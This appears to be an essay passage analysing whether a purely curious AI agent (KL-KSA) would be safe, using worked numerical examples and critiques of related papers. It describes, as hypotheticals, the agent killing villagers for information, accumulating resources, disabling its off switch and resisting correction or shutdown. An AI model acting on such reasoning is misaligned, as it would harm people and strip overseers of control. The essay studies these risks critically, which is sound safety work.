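*Taking the AI's Perspective* draws a wider lesson from a breeding experiment of the late 1970s, in which Michael Wade and colleagues selected groups of beetles for slow population growth. Some of the resulting beetles laid fewer eggs, some matured more slowly, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae, whereas one might have hoped for beetles that ate modestly. The analogy proves nothing about curious machines, but it illustrates how badly people can guess the solutions that an optimizing process will find when nobody has specified what it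 should avoid.

### A worked example

The remaining support for the conclusion is premise 5, that killing people would destroy future information. An example shows how far this protects them.

Suppose a village holds 40 independent yes-or-no facts that only living villagers can reveal. Watching the villagers for one step reveals one fact, giving the agent 1 bit. A destructive scan takes one step, kills the villagers and shows which of 64 equally probable theories of their brains is right, giving 6 bits. The agent can also build a particle accelerator on the site, as Alexander imagines happening to the whole Earth. Building it takes five steps and destroys the village, after which the accelerator yields 3 bits per step for up to 100 steps. The agent can do only one thing at a time.

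| Steps until the planning date | Most informative plan | Expected gain | Gain from watching only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan | 6 bits | 1 bit |
| 8 | Watch for 7 steps, then scan | 13 bits | 8 bits |
| 20 | Scan, build, run the accelerator for 14 steps | 48 bits | 20 bits |
| 146 | Watch for 40 steps, scan, build, run the accelerator for 100 steps | 346 bits | 40 bits |

With one step left, the agent chooses the scan over quiet observation, but with eight steps left it observes first, because the scan is fatal and would end the observation. If the scan were harmless, the agent could do it at any point and still gain 13 bits.

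A longer horizon doesn't always make the agent less harmful. With a horizon of nine to 106 steps, it kills the villagers at once, because each step of watching them gains 1 bit but delays an accelerator that yields 3. With more than 106 steps, it again starts by watching, and with 146 it can learn everything.

The agent kills the villagers under all four plans. Irreversibility affects only when it kills them, because it gains nothing by keeping them alive once they have nothing left to reveal before the planning date. The eight-step agent kills them with 33 facts still unread because it doesn't count anything it could learn after that date.

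The agent also has less reason to avoid irreversible harm to an individual than to humanity as a whole. If a thousand villagers have the same kind of brain, the agent can get all 6 bits by scanning one of them, and it loses only what it could still have learned from that person.

I chose these numbers to make the reversals visible, and other numbers would favour the villagers for longer. If the accelerator yielded half a bit per step, the agent would read all 40 facts before building it, provided it had enough time. In a class of all computable worlds, the agent would also never be quite certain that it had nothing left to learn from people. But the same would be true of the accelerator, so the agent would still choose whichever it expected to yield more information.

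### Why a curious agent would seek power

The score that KL-KSA maximizes has no term for anyone's life, health or freedom, but this doesn't make the agent neutral toward them. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) explains why, using the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue's goal didn't depend on how many pieces stood on black squares, yet its moves kept changing that number. A powerful agent likewise changes anything that keeps it from a higher score.

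Many things would help the agent learn, most clearly instruments. Suppose it has one instrument that reads 1 bit per step, and it can double its number of instruments by spending three steps on construction. With five steps left, it should only read, since building first would give it 4 bits instead of 5. With 30 steps left, it can spend 24 of them building up to 256 instruments and read for the last six, which yields 1,536 bits instead of 30. If there is that much to learn, a patient curious agent spends most of its time acquiring equipment.

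The equipment needs energy, materials and space, which people also use. The ideal KL-KSA already has unlimited computing power, but any real version could plan better and analyse more data with faster computers.

A knowledge seeker would also disable an off switch, just as the one in the library example would disable whatever might rewrite its code, because staying on helps it learn. If it expects to gain 20 bits before its planning date, but there is a 30 percent chance that its operators will shut it down before it starts, disabling the switch is worth up to 6 bits to it. Orseau told MIRI that future AIs will probably face a huge number of attempts to crack or modify them. A knowledge seeker has a reason to resist any attempt that it expects to reduce what it learns, even one meant to correct a mistake in its design.

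Curiosity gives a knowledge-seeking agent such as KL-KSA reasons to take control, but only as a means of gaining information. The agent would accept its own destruction on the last step before its planning horizon if that was the most informative action left. It might also leave people in charge of a laboratory that was already producing information faster than the agent could by taking over. But its goal includes no reason to avoid taking control except the information it would lose by doing so.

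### Hayashi and Takahashi on curiosity and power

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that curiosity can directly lead an agent to seek power, even when power doesn't increase its reward.

Their measure of power is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about what happens next. An agent at a panel with eight buttons, each of which lights a different lamp, has an empowerment of 3 bits. If all the buttons do the same thing, its empowerment is 0.

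They study Self-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by learning to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy, $\zeta$ the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, and $\mathcal I$ its empowerment. Over the next $k$ steps, their central equation amounts to

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathcal{I}-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\right]$$

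where $\mathcal{E}$ is variational empowerment, an approximation that is easier to compute. As Self-AIXI learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the sum shrinks to zero, so $\mathcal{E}$ rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that a universal agent maximizes empowerment and tends to seek power.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the equation. When the sum shrinks, the approximation gets closer to the true empowerment, but the true empowerment need not change. An agent locked in a room where every action has the same result can learn to predict its own policy perfectly. $\mathcal{E}$ then reaches its maximum for that room, which is 0 bits, and the equation gives the agent no reason to leave.

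The derivation doesn't cover an agent without reward either, because it defines $\pi^*$ as the policy with the highest expected reward. Without rewards, all actions tie and $\pi^*$ could be any policy. If information gain replaced reward, $\pi^*$ would be the policy of KL-KSA, and the same calculation would show only that a curious agent can learn to predict its own curious behaviour.

Hayashi and Takahashi also treat maximizing empowerment as a form of curiosity, but it can conflict with seeking information. An agent that already knows what all eight buttons do has an empowerment of 3 bits at the panel and nothing to learn there. At a fixed telescope with no controls, it has an empowerment of 0 but might learn 1 bit per step. KL-KSA goes to the telescope. Their illustration doesn't distinguish the two goals, because one of the regions it compares offers both more control and more information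 than the other.

In their background material, they also wrongly state that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which it gives a positive prior probability. Orseau proved in 2010 that this is false for the class of all computable environments.

The paper describes its results as mainly conceptual and reports no experiments. Its warning that even an AI scientist with purely intellectual motives might seek power is still reasonable. The example of the multiplying instruments supports this warning better than the equation does, and it does not depend on a reward.

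### Whether anyone could build such an agent

So far the argument has granted premise 1, that the superintelligence really is purely curious. Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make one. Developers can reward an AI for behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals produce the same behaviour in training. Alexander gives three examples:

- An AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system might empty the solar system, because then there would be nothing left to be ignorant of.
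- An AI that is curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, who would complicate matters.
- An AI that equates interest with complexity might replace people with random noise.

The theory of knowledge-seeking agents answers the first and last of these. KL-KSA places no value on noise or on making the world easier to predict. This is progress on defining curiosity, since Alexander suspected that something boring would satisfy most formal definitions too well. But a correct definition doesn't help developers who can only reward behaviour and hope that the intended goal results.

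Even excellent research wouldn't prove that an AI values knowledge for its own sake. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another supplement to the same book, points out that an agent can calculate how useful information would be for some other goal and investigate on that basis, without any curiosity. In one of its examples, a superintelligence that wants the tastiest cheesecake uses a whole galaxy for a million years of experiments, then turns every other galaxy it controls into cheesecake made with the best recipe it found. During the experiments, an observer might easily mistake it for a curious agent.

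Musk argues against programming morality directly into an AI, partly because of the "Waluigi effect", the idea that an AI trained to be good can easily flip into its opposite. Alexander finds little evidence for this effect and notes that, if it were real, a curious AI could also flip and prefer dull moon dust to interesting cities.

Alexander prefers AIs that follow orders, at least for now. Someone who orders an AI to be curious can tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people, whereas an AI whose own goal is curiosity has no reason to obey. Yudkowsky's 2011 paper supports this second claim. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he doesn't now want anyone killed, and an agent would generally protect its present goal in the same way. However, an obedient AI is only as safe as the people giving it orders.

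### A limited appetite and a penalty for harm

A defender could reply that this finite supply of information limits a knowledge seeker's appetite, whereas a reward seeker could go on collecting forever.

The limit on how much information the agent can gain is too weak to protect people. In the village, the agent could gain only 346 bits in total, and it killed the villagers while gathering that information. Even an agent with nothing left to learn would be indifferent between sparing people and destroying them.

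The finite supply of information is more useful when designers add a penalty for killing. With 20 steps left, the agent gains 48 bits by killing the villagers and 20 by only watching them, so a penalty above 28 bits makes it spare them. With 146 steps left, the penalty has to exceed 306 bits. A penalty larger than the entropy of the agent's beliefs always outweighs what it could learn from a plan that is certain to kill. If the agent's prior has infinite entropy, no finite penalty is guaranteed to be large enough.

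A penalty deters the agent less when harm is only possible than when it is certain. If a plan has a 1 percent chance of killing the villagers, only a hundredth of the penalty counts against it, so the penalty would have to exceed 34,600 to outweigh a possible gain of 346 bits.

The designers also have to define the harm they want to penalize, and a penalty for killing wouldn't deter an agent from holding people captive. Yudkowsky compares a nearly complete list of values to a telephone number with one wrong digit, which connects the caller to someone else entirely. Agents that defer to mentors depend less on such a definition because they rely on what a trusted person would do. With a penalty or a mentor, though, the protection no longer comes from curiosity, and an agent designed to collect stamps would need the same measures just as much.

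### Modelling the world without acting in it

KL-KSA has a mixture that predicts and a planner that chooses actions. The villagers die because of the planner. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building something like the predicting part alone, which they called Scientist AI. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would have no goals in the world and take no actions to achieve any. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop the idea.

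Such a system is more like Solomonoff induction than a knowledge-seeking agent. It would update its beliefs if given records of the village, but it would have no reason to seek the scan. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

A system that only observes gives up the ability that KL-KSA's main theorem guarantees, which is learning to predict the results of actions that nobody takes. In the town where illness and living alone are correlated, a system that only reads the figures will never learn which causes which. It should forever put the chance that a person forced to live alone would be ill at 50 percent. That is acceptable for a guardrail, since a 50 percent risk of illness is reason enough to block the action, but not for science, where someone has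 to do an experiment to find the cause.

People could ask the system which experiment would be most informative and then decide whether to carry it out. On the figures above, it would score forcing people to live alone at 0.531 bits and continuing to watch them at 0. A research ethics committee would reject the forced isolation. If a laboratory instead always ran the top-ranked experiment without review, the system and the laboratory together would behave like KL-KSA.
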